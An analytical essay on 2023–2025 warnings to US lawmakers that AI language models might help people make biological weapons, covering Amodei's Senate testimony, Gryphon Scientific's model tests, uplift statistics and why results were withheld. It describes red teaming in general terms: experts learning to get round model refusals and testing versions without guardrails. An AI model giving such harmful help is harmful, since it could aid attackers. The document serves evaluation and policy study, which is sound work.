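# Warnings to lawmakers about AI and biological weapons, 2023–2025: the private evidence and how the forecasts fared

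## AI models, biological weapons and evidence kept private

A biological weapon uses a bacterium, a virus or a toxin to harm people, animals or crops. Between 2023 and 2025, company executives, a biosecurity contractor, think-tank researchers and former employees of AI companies told American legislators and officials that AI models were beginning to help people make such weapons. They were talking mostly about large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In the best-known warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a substantial risk was two to three years away (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*, 2023).

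Amodei and several of the others relied on tests whose details they did not publish, so lawmakers had to decide how seriously to take results that outside scientists could not check.

### Knowledge and skill

Much of the science behind biological weapons has been in the open literature for decades. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that state and terrorist programmes stalled because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In her view, access to information and technology was never the main obstacle for either.

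Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, then sent detailed protocols and samples of the agent to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff still could not produce the weapon on their own, and success took five years. Scientists from the institute had to travel to Stepnogorsk and work beside their colleagues, and it then took three more years of testing to adapt the process to the local equipment and conditions. The staff were professionals with state support and detailed instructions, so the case is strong evidence against the idea that instructions are enough to make such a weapon.

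Some tacit knowledge belongs to a single person, who may not know that a habit of theirs makes an experiment work, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that covert groups have difficulty building either kind because secrecy hinders learning.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a good enough model could make up for some shortcomings of the internet, which is full of contradictory advice and cannot respond when a procedure goes wrong. The model could point to the reliable source, help with the failed step and supply some of the know-how that published papers leave out. Anthropic also points out that standard kits and cheaper made-to-order DNA have lowered some of the material barriers, which makes know-how a larger share of the barriers that remain.

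Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not confer manual skill. Brent and McKelvey disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. They think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they argue that language models can put into words what made projects like his succeed. The parallel with germs is imperfect because chemicals do not have to be kept alive, though Brent and McKelvey also draw on past efforts to document laboratory work with contagious viruses. Experiments are needed to settle the disagreement over how much of the necessary skill can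 be taught in words.

### Uplift, and the baseline it depends on

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. The baseline is how well the same person does without the model, which in most studies means with an internet search.

In an invented example, researchers randomly split 200 people of similar background into two groups of 100 and give everyone the same difficult task. Both groups may search the internet, and one also gets a chatbot. With the chatbot, 12 people succeed; with search alone, 10 do. The uplift is 2 percentage points. It is also a 20 per cent increase, since 12 is a fifth more than 10, and a speaker can pick whichever figure suits the occasion. Saying that 12 people succeeded with the chatbot's help would be true but quite misleading, because about ten of them would probably have succeeded anyway. If only 1 person had succeeded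 with search alone, the same 12 successes would be 12 times as many.

The example also shows why real studies are so often inconclusive. A result of 12 against 10 could easily be luck, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 7 points to plus 11. To detect a true gap of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need roughly 3,800 people in each group. Anthropic's first laboratory pilot had 8 participants in all. OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could have detected only very large effects.

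Baselines also vary with the user, so one model can give a trained virologist and a beginner quite different amounts of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. It notes that even a small relative gain may matter for a state programme, which has the specialists and equipment to exploit it.

Organizations have used "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for this kind of study, RAND researchers used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, applied it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. Anthropic gave it no methodological definition. OpenAI used it for changes between one model version and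 the next, although its 2024 study used it for gains in human performance.

### Red teaming and the correct answer

Most of the early evidence came from red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help from a model. Anthropic described its procedure in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Specialists first decide which information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. They then spend a hundred hours or more questioning the model and learning how to get round its refusals, and developers turn the specialists' knowledge into automated tests. The specialists may also work with a version that lacks some or all of the usual guardrails, such as trained refusals and monitoring, that developers add to prevent harmful help. This is a sensible way to find out the worst the model can do, but the results may describe a version that the public could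 not have used.

Red teaming can establish that a model answers a dangerous question correctly, but this does not show that the model provides uplift, since the same answer may be easy to find with a search engine. Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that tested models for AI developers, wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) that his firm's red-team study alone could not determine whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or a library.

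A second difficulty is that a model's usefulness depends on the user's expertise. An expert knows what to ask next and recognises a wrong answer. If a model gets a question right three times in ten, an expert can pick out the three good answers, but a beginner can't tell which they are. A high score from an expert tester may therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice.

### Four levels of claim

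The warnings make claims of very different strength, often in neighbouring sentences. Four levels cover them.

| Level | What the speaker claims | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model gives correct answers | Question sets, red teaming |
| Planning | People plan better with the model | Trials in which experts grade written plans |
| Laboratory work | People do the practical work better with the model | Trials at the laboratory bench |
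| Attack | More people can carry out an attack | Inference from the other three levels, and real cases |

Evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge does not establish that a user can plan with it, because the user still has to ask the right questions, put the answers in order and notice what is missing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of a laboratory trial, criticises benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which models now often beat experts, because they do not show whether a novice can get an expert-level answer from the model or apply it over a long and complicated task.

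Anthropic has given volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon, then had biodefence experts grade the drafts. These exercises test only what people can write, and the company calls them imperfect proxies for the real thing. In an earlier study, described in Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices did somewhat better with a model, but the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Laboratory trials test practical work directly, but they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports one small pilot, found few earlier public, systematic trials of this kind.

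The widest gap is between laboratory work and an attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that an agent is not yet a weapon, and that each later stage calls for different skills and offers new chances to ruin the material. If a group has an even chance of completing each of five steps, its chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If a model raises the chance of success on two of the steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance roughly triples, to about 10 per cent. But if one of the other three steps is close to impossible for that group, the overall chance stays close to zero however good the model's advice on the rest. The calculation can therefore support either worry or scepticism, depending on the difficulty of the steps that the model does not help with.

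How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, who gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, from organised groups, which can pool their skills and put the same information to practical use. A study that found no effect among novices working alone would therefore not settle whether AI helps a trained team.

### Why testers withhold results

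Testers most often justify keeping evidence private by citing information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. A list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well is also a guide for misusing it. For this reason, OpenAI withheld the full set of tasks and the grading rubric from its 2024 study, though it published the scores.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, used *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* to propose rules for the existing practice of withholding some evidence. Developers would publish a study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. They would share detailed threat scenarios and methods only with trusted parties, such as government agencies and other developers. Only the people responsible for fixing a model's specific weaknesses would learn of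 them. The Forum is also concerned about "attention hazards", meaning that a report may give someone a harmful idea.

Some of the secrecy protects commercial interests. The Forum's private categories also include proprietary datasets and custom-built tests, which cost money to make and have value to a competitor. Contracts may also limit what is published. Gryphon Scientific worked for the developers whose models it examined, and Casagrande limited his statement to "what can be shared publicly". He did not describe the contract terms, but consultants usually owe their clients confidentiality, and an outsider can test an unguarded model only if its owner provides access.

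Some of the experts the Forum consulted favour more openness when a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while the Forum's scheme allows researchers to keep most of the detail private when a model crosses a threshold. Reassuring results would then be published in more detail than alarming ones. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the private detail would show a serious danger or only weak evidence of one.

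### Where lawmakers heard the warnings

Amodei testified under oath at an open Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) contains the full exchange and his prepared statement, so anyone can check his exact words. The transcript isn't enough to check the tests behind his testimony, because he described the findings at what he called a "very coarse level of detail".

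In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine private "AI Insight Forums", which Miller (2023) followed for the website Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. More than sixty-five senators came to the first, on 13 September, to hear 22 executives, campaigners and experts. The organisers barred the press and did not let senators ask questions, a rule that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained about to reporters (Michigan Public, 2023). Outsiders know about that session from official statements, leaks and participants' accounts. Some participants in later forums also supplied written statements, including Casagrande, whose statement survives. He attended the eighth forum, on 6 December, for which Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts.

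Private briefings leave the least public record, since the public gets no transcript. Amodei offered one to any interested senator, and told the subcommittee that Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting". Schumer had arranged classified AI briefings for senators that summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. Casagrande took a box of test tubes to the White House to show officials what a chatbot had told him to assemble, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Such briefings can include sensitive detail that a hearing leaves out, but no opposing expert is there to question it.

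### The statements in order

- **8 March 2023:** Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND, testifies to the Senate. Amodei later cites his concerns.
- **25 July 2023:** Amodei testifies to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law.
- **13 September 2023:** Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, raises Llama 2 at the first closed forum. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and Meta can no longer control its use.
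- **6 December 2023:** Casagrande submits his statement to the eighth forum.
- **17 September 2024:** William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testifies to the subcommittee that heard Amodei, at a session transcribed by Hendrix (2024), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.
- **2025:** Anthropic, on releasing its model Claude Opus 4, announces that it can no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

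## Dario Amodei's Senate testimony, July 2023

Amodei testified four days after Anthropic and six other AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, wanted to use the hearing to write enforceable laws. The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, talked mostly about regulation and keeping AI under human control. None of the witnesses specialized in biological weapons, and only Amodei had test results to report.

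Amodei gave the subcommittee a six-page written statement and then a shorter spoken one. In both, he reported a modest finding about the models of 2023 and made a forecast based on it. Most of the attention went to the forecast.

### What the tests had found

Anthropic had spent six months with outside biosecurity experts, studying whether language models could supply the knowledge for some of the harder steps in producing a biological weapon. According to Amodei, this knowledge could not be found on Google or in textbooks. The models filled in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", which he took as the first signs of risk. The finding concerned the knowledge models could supply, and he did not claim that using a model had improved anyone's planning or laboratory work.

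Anthropic gave a longer account the next day in its post on red teaming. The experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the model through a secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public version. Over six months, that comes to about six hours a week in total. That is not much for what Amodei called an "intensive study", though 150 hours is more than the 100 that Anthropic suggests as a minimum for one field.

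Anthropic reported that the models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts tried but frequent in others, which the company did not name. It found signs that larger models did better. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work, compared with having only the internet, and could let that person do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

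That is a claim about uplift, but the post contains no measurement of it. Anthropic listed the comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. "Small" and "growing" were therefore judgements by people who had worked closely with the model, and the statement that the missing knowledge was not on Google seems to have been one too. Specialists know their own literature, so their judgement has some value, but they may underrate how far a determined amateur can get with ordinary searching.

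The post was more encouraging about safeguards. Simple changes in training reduced the harmful answers, and automatic filters made it harder to extract the long series of expert-level answers an attacker would need. Anthropic had already added both to its public model but published no figures for either.

### The forecast and its wording

Amodei stated his forecast several times that afternoon, and his wording varied. The table compares his written statement with his spoken testimony, as it appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official published record.

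| Occasion | What Amodei forecast | Condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | "a substantial risk" that models could supply "all the missing pieces", giving many more people the "technical capability" for a large attack | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | Two to three years |
| Spoken opening | The same "substantial risk", "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" | None | Two to three years |
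| Answer to Blumenthal | Biological risks are "likely to come" | None | Two to three years |
| Last answer to Hawley | "a really bad time" | "If we don't have things in place" that restrain the use of AI | "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" |

With the condition about guardrails, Amodei was predicting what models could do for attackers if developers and lawmakers did nothing, and his point was that they could act. Leaving it out turned the forecast into a prediction that many more people would be able to carry out attacks. He most likely omitted it because he was cutting six pages down to a few minutes. In the next sentences he told the senators that Anthropic had put safeguards on its own models, and the next day Anthropic's post restored the condition with the words "if unmitigated". Still, anyone who listened only to the opening heard the stronger forecast.

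A second, less obvious change made the spoken claim stronger. Amodei wrote that a model that filled in the missing pieces could give more people the "technical capability" for an attack, but he said aloud that it would enable them "to carry out" one. A group with the technical capability may still fail to obtain materials, keep its plans secret or spread an agent effectively.

"Substantial" and "likely" also mean different things to a forecaster. Many people would call a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe substantial, while "likely" usually means more than even odds. Amodei never gave a number. He said "likely" in the middle of a rambling answer about how to measure the dangers of superhuman AI, and he may have meant only that the danger would exist by then, not that anyone would act on it. Reading the word as a considered revision of his written statement would be a mistake.

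Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's ranking Republican, asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once. Amodei replied that tests for AI models had to come quickly, and that "to focus people's minds on the biorisks" he would "really target" 2025 and 2026. He probably meant those years both as a prediction of when the danger would arrive and as a deadline for having the tests ready.

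The two ways of stating the date also differ slightly. Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026, while the calendar years 2025 and 2026 run from about 17 to about 41 months after it. The "some chance of 2024" moves the earliest date to within half a year of the hearing. Anyone judging the forecast has to choose among these windows, and the choice can affect the verdict.

### From computing power to biology

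Amodei called his extrapolation "straightforward". He based it on an argument about the pace of AI in general, which he set out in his written statement. The senators did not examine that argument.

Amodei wrote that one can roughly measure the power or intelligence of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. He did not multiply these rates together, but doing so gives annual growth of about 5.7 times (2 × 1.4 × 2) at the slow end and 20 times (5 × 2 × 2) at the fast end. At those rates, the total would be 32 to 400 times the starting point after two years and about 180 to 8,000 times after three.

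Several steps separate these multiples from a biological attack:

1. The inputs keep growing at those rates for two to three years.
2. Models become more capable, in a predictable way, as the inputs grow.
3. The improvement extends to the particular knowledge that weapon-makers lack.
4. Models become reliable enough to supply all of it.
5. People who have that knowledge can then carry out an attack.

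Amodei supported the first two steps mainly with his own experience. He cited no source for the growth rates, but wrote that he had been among the researchers who first documented the trend, at OpenAI in 2018, and had seen it hold many times since. His example was humour. Two years earlier, people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, and by 2023 chatbots often did. This is fair evidence that models had improved quickly and in ways that surprised people, but it gives little idea of how much a given increase in chips, speed and algorithms improves ability, which only tests can establish. A model trained with 32 times the resources does not give 32 times as many correct answers, and if it already answers half the questions correctly, it can at most double its score.

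The third step has better support than the testimony suggests. Anthropic's own biology tests gave direct signs that larger models did better, and there is no obvious reason why a model that reads and reasons better in general would not do so in biology. But by Amodei's own account, the missing knowledge was not in textbooks. A model trained on text can learn it only from specialist papers and similar writing, or by working it out from what people have written. The models of 2023 already supplied some of the pieces, so models must be able to learn some of it in these ways. Whether they can learn all of it depends on the disputed role of tacit knowledge, since extra chips do not help much with skills that nobody has written down.

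Reliability, the fourth step, could improve quickly. Anthropic's post points out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs ten correct answers and the user cannot spot a wrong one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time gets all ten right in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent accuracy the figure is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. An unreliable model might therefore go from nearly useless to very useful without a large improvement on single questions, which is the best argument for taking an early warning seriously. However, this calculation cannot be used to predict when models would reach 99 per cent. To estimate that, a forecaster would want the scores of successive models on the same biology questions. Anthropic had built quantitative tests and had some evidence on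 how results varied with model size, so it may well have had such scores, but it did not publish them.

Amodei gave little argument for the last step. In his spoken remarks he called scarce expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks", but he did not go on to discuss the others, which would remain even if a model made expertise easy to get.

Two parts of the written statement are also in tension. Early on, Amodei called AI progress "predictable". Towards the end he wrote that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and that it was hard to know all the bad behaviour a model was capable of without releasing it widely. Both can be true if models improve smoothly overall while particular abilities appear without much notice. But in that case nobody could use the smooth trend to predict, to within a year, when models would gain a particular ability, such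 as filling in every missing step of weapons production.

The growth in computing was a good reason to expect that models would answer biology questions much better by 2025 or 2026, and enough reason to start testing them properly. But it could not by itself support a claim about attacks or a window of two to three years. Amodei must have based the window on the unpublished scores, the experts' judgement, or both.

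### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic disclosed how long the study had taken, roughly how many hours the experts had spent on it and what they had concluded, but not how many experts there were or who they were. It also withheld the questions, the biological agents and production steps they covered, the share of answers that were correct and the size of the difference between larger and smaller models. Neither Amodei nor the post identified which version of the model the experts had tested. In December, Casagrande wrote that Anthropic had originally approached his firm to test its models and that the firm had done so with several dozen questions.

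Information hazards justify some of this secrecy, and Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive". Publishing the number of experts, or an overall score for each of several models without the questions, seems less dangerous and would have let outsiders examine the weakest parts of the forecast.

The secrecy also makes the forecast difficult to check. Amodei predicted that models would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces", and only people who have seen the list of those pieces can tell whether a later model does so. Other researchers can test models against their own lists, but neither a pass nor a fail would show whether the forecast was right.

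Amodei offered private briefings instead of details. In his written statement, he said that people from the US government and private research institutes had already attended one and found the results "disquieting." In his spoken testimony, he mentioned only the government officials. He did not say how many people had attended, which agencies they worked for or what had disquieted them, and the public has only his word for their reaction. It is reasonable to believe him, since he was under oath and the officials could have contradicted him. But they could have been reacting to strong evidence or to a frightening subject, and his description doesn't show which.

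To Anthropic's credit, Amodei wrote that government and third parties should take the lead in this sort of testing, and the post called for impartial outside organisations that could handle sensitive information. If such an organisation had repeated the tests in 2023, the senators would have had an independent result to compare with Anthropic's.

### In the hearing room

Blumenthal had read the statements in advance, and he repeated the timeline before any witness had spoken. He told the panel that "a number of you" had "put the timeline at 2 years" before the most severe biological dangers appeared, and that it might be shorter because of the quantity of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms. Amodei had described a risk in two to three years, subject to a condition. Blumenthal kept the lower number and left out the condition. He was also wrong to suggest that growth in chips,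 speed and algorithms might shorten the timeline, because Amodei had already based his estimate on that growth.

Later he said that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and that the witnesses had described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. In his answer, Amodei distinguished the biological risks, which he said would come in two to three years, from the risks of truly autonomous systems, which would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio was less sure of the timing. Judging by his own field, he said, it might be a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

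Blumenthal also let slip that he knew more than the public did about how Anthropic had tested its model. Near the end, he referred to a conversation in which Amodei had apparently contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students for the same task. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to name the other company. He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he thought it more important that the rules could change as people learned, because a test may look reliable and later turn out to have missed something. For biology, he said, the key had been to have world experts and "to zero in on a few things".

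The hearing went no further into the evidence. No senator asked what the models had got right, how often, or whether a search engine would have done as well. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, about privacy and songwriters' livelihoods. The subcommittee left the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the contents page of the published volume lists only one additional submission, a newspaper article about low-paid workers in Kenya who had screened disturbing text for ChatGPT.

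Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, which Amodei guessed was in the "low double digits" as a percentage. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 per cent, and Amodei accepted this as broadly correct. Amodei added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. When Hawley pressed him on whether Google might build Claude into its search engine, Amodei would say only that it was not happening at present.

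Hawley didn't ask the obvious follow-up, whether a company with such investors gained from warning about its own technology, a charge critics later made. He worried that a few large corporations would control AI, and he never mentioned biology during the hearing. Amodei had addressed a related question in his written statement: why he was building something he thought so dangerous. He answered that the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks, that giving up the technology in the United States would hand it to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI to work. When Amodei named 2025 and 2026 at the end, Hawley thanked the witnesses and moved on to whether Americans should own their personal data.

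### In the newspapers

The headlines emphasized biology much more than the senators had. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023) also appeared in the Indianapolis Business Journal. Bloomberg named Amodei in its headline, *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted Blumenthal on human extinction and Hawley on safeguards in general, but neither quotation was about a biological attack. It quoted Amodei's finding that AI tools could fill in some steps but left out his qualification, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". It also joined the end of one of his sentences to the beginning of the next and added the word "By", which cut "substantial risk" and the two-to-three-year window from the quotation.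 The article did report that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon and that Amodei called this a medium-term risk, which many readers would have found more useful than the missing caveat.

The Post reported that Amodei feared AI could create "dangerous virus strains" in as little as two years, though he had not mentioned viruses in either statement. The same article said that some researchers disagreed with the short timelines for "supersmart" AI, and that sceptics thought hype could help companies sell their products. Those objections were to predictions of superhuman machines. Bloomberg reported that Amodei warned AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence, which sounds more like Bengio's testimony than his.

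Other outlets quoted him more carefully. Fox News and The Washington Times (2023) both quoted the spoken forecast at length and kept the words "incompletely and unreliably". The Washington Times also reported that Anthropic had given a similar warning at the UN Security Council earlier that month, but it repeated Blumenthal's line about two years without correcting it.

None of these five reports included the written condition about guardrails beside the forecast, and none gave the years 2025 and 2026. The Post came closest to including the condition, with a version of the remark to Hawley about having "things in place". None quoted a biosecurity specialist on whether the forecast was plausible. Reporters on a deadline could hardly have tested it, and Amodei had given them few details to check.

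Summaries of the hearing from the offices of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley left out Amodei's forecast about people using AI to make biological weapons. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Blumenthal's office, covered elections, rogue AI, competition with China and the reporting of accidents. It also included Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI might develop a pandemic virus on its own. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office, listed Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moved overseas, and did not mention biology.

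### What Amodei asked for

Amodei made three requests. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, which could be stolen. He also wanted compulsory tests for new and more powerful models, starting with national security risks such as biology. Finally, he asked for public funding for the science of measurement, because without good tests a regulator's approval would be "a rubber stamp". He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the work, but told Hawley that he did not mind whether Congress used a new agency or existing ones so long as it moved fast.

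Amodei's supply-chain request did not fit well with his timetable. When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, Amodei said that moving the factories looked likely to take five to seven years, compared with two to three years for "some of these very scary applications". If his forecast was right, new American chip plants would come too late to help with biological risks, but tests and better protection against model theft could be ready in time.

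Under his proposal, developers would test a model at regular points during training and before release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. This went well beyond the White House commitments, which were voluntary. Amodei wrote that given the difficulty of controlling AI systems, there was "a real possibility" that strict standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped the standards would instead push companies to compete on safety. Writing that a slowdown might be necessary was striking for the head of an AI company, and it counts against the simplest version of the charge that he was only advertising. He left the point out of his spoken remarks, and nobody asked him about it. Blumenthal, speaking of calls for a pause, said he didn't think one was going to happen.

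Amodei was also more measured about open-weight models than his forecast might suggest. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about Llama, and Blumenthal asked the witnesses about the dangers of releasing models openly. Bengio, who had supported open software throughout his career, argued that bad actors would not need much expertise to misuse a capable open model. Amodei said he shared this view. But he said that for the open models already released "the risks are relatively limited", and that he wasn't sure he objected to them, taken narrowly. By then Meta had released Llama 2, the model that Harris raised at the first closed forum seven weeks later.

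Amodei objected to the direction in which open models were heading. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off users who misuse it, but it loses these abilities once it publishes the parameters. A sufficiently capable open model would therefore not meet the guardrail condition in his written forecast, however careful other developers are. He saw a similar danger in stolen models and in models that bad actors train themselves. Blumenthal's office quoted him as saying that the scaling of open models was "going down a very dangerous path", but left out his remark that the risks so far were limited.

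## Rocco Casagrande's account of the tests, December 2023

Some details that Amodei had withheld from the senators became public before the end of the year. In November 2023 Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* named Gryphon Scientific as the firm that had conducted the 150 hours of questioning, though Anthropic would not comment further on the findings. Three weeks later Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair and a former United Nations weapons inspector, submitted a written statement to Schumer's eighth forum. He gave no scores, but he described how his team had questioned the models, how often it had repeated the questions and why he expected the answers to improve.

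Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023. Its testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Casagrande wrote about language models in general and named only Anthropic as a client, so readers cannot tell which findings concern Claude.

### The questions and the answers

The team wrote a rubric of several dozen questions that covered a weapons project from beginning to end and concentrated on knowledge a would-be attacker would probably lack. The testers put each question to the models at least ten times, because a language model generates its answers partly at random and can answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

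The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly every time. Casagrande thought they could help people with little training make basic choices and fix laboratory work that had gone wrong, and could help experienced scientists with the parts of a project outside their training. A member of his team with postdoctoral experience in a relevant field found that the models could solve common laboratory problems in that field about as well as a postdoctoral researcher.

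These findings are compatible with Anthropic's summary in July, which described expert-level answers as infrequent in most areas, because a model can occasionally be right about almost any topic without being dependable on more than a few. The findings are evidence about knowledge, the lowest of the four levels of claim, and they depend on the judgement of specialists who worked for the developers. A consultancy that sells safety tests has some incentive to find danger and some incentive not to embarrass its clients. However, Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be", which suggests that he had not expected to be alarmed.

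Anthropic also asked Gryphon which kinds of misuse it should train its models not to assist. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who proposed scenarios well beyond weapons, such as damage to an ecosystem or to the biotechnology industry. The original rubric covered only weapons, so its results don't cover these other scenarios.

### What repeated questioning measures

Asking a model the same question ten times gives a rough estimate of how often it answers correctly. A model that is right one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and one that is right one time in five has an 89 per cent chance. "At least sometimes" could therefore describe anything from a lucky guess to a dependable answer. "Nearly always" is more informative, but a model that is right only three-quarters of the time still has about a one-in-four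 chance of giving nine or ten correct answers out of ten.

Errors on single questions compound over a long task, as in the earlier ten-answer example, but they do less harm to a user who can spot them. For example, an ordinary technical task might have six steps, each requiring one correct answer from the model. One user asks every question ten times and can recognise a correct answer, while another can't tell which answers are correct and accepts the first one each time.

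| How often the model is right on each question | Chance of six correct answers for the user who recognises them | Chance for the user who takes the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | 1 in a million |
| 40 per cent | 96 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 53 per cent |

If the model answered each question accurately 40 per cent of the time, a tester who asked ten times would almost certainly get an accurate answer to each of the six at least once. That would be useful for an expert to know, but a beginner who asked each question once and needed all six answers to be right would fail more than 99 times in 100. Gryphon's testers were experts, as were the scientists whom Casagrande thought the models could help, but those scientists would be closer to beginners on topics outside their training.

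Beginners can do somewhat better than the last column suggests. At 70 per cent accuracy, asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer would raise their chance of completing the task from 12 per cent to at least 38 per cent. They could also test an answer and ask again if it fails, though this would take time and materials. But all these figures assume that the model's mistakes are random. If a model has learned something false, it will keep repeating it, so asking again will not help and may make the user more confident in the mistake.

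Later test reports show why the counting rule matters. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) counted some tests as passed if any of 100 attempts succeeded and others only if the first attempt did. For questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, it used the consensus of ten attempts, and the model scored 69 per cent. Scores from these different tests are not comparable, but readers can see which rule produced each percentage. Casagrande used words such as "sometimes" and "nearly always" with the senators, without giving a percentage or a counting rule.

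### The simulated earlier models

In his statement, Casagrande compared models over time. With the developers' help, Gryphon tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. Casagrande did not explain how the developers made these versions. They may have used smaller models, or copies saved earlier in training.

This test "involved more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times". He probably meant 10,000 times each, though he could have meant 10,000 answers in all. Repetition on this scale makes sense for weak models that are hardly ever right, because it lets a tester distinguish a model that never gets the answer right from one that is just beginning to. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26 per cent, while one that fails 10,000 times out of 10,000 almost certainly has a rate below 0.03 per cent.

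More than a dozen questions at 10,000 attempts each comes to at least 130,000 answers, and a specialist who spent one minute on each would need over a year of full-time work to mark them all. Gryphon must have used software, or questions with answers that are easy to check, such as multiple choice. Automated marking of long answers was still unsettled some time later. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reported early signs that a program could match human experts, but called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions.

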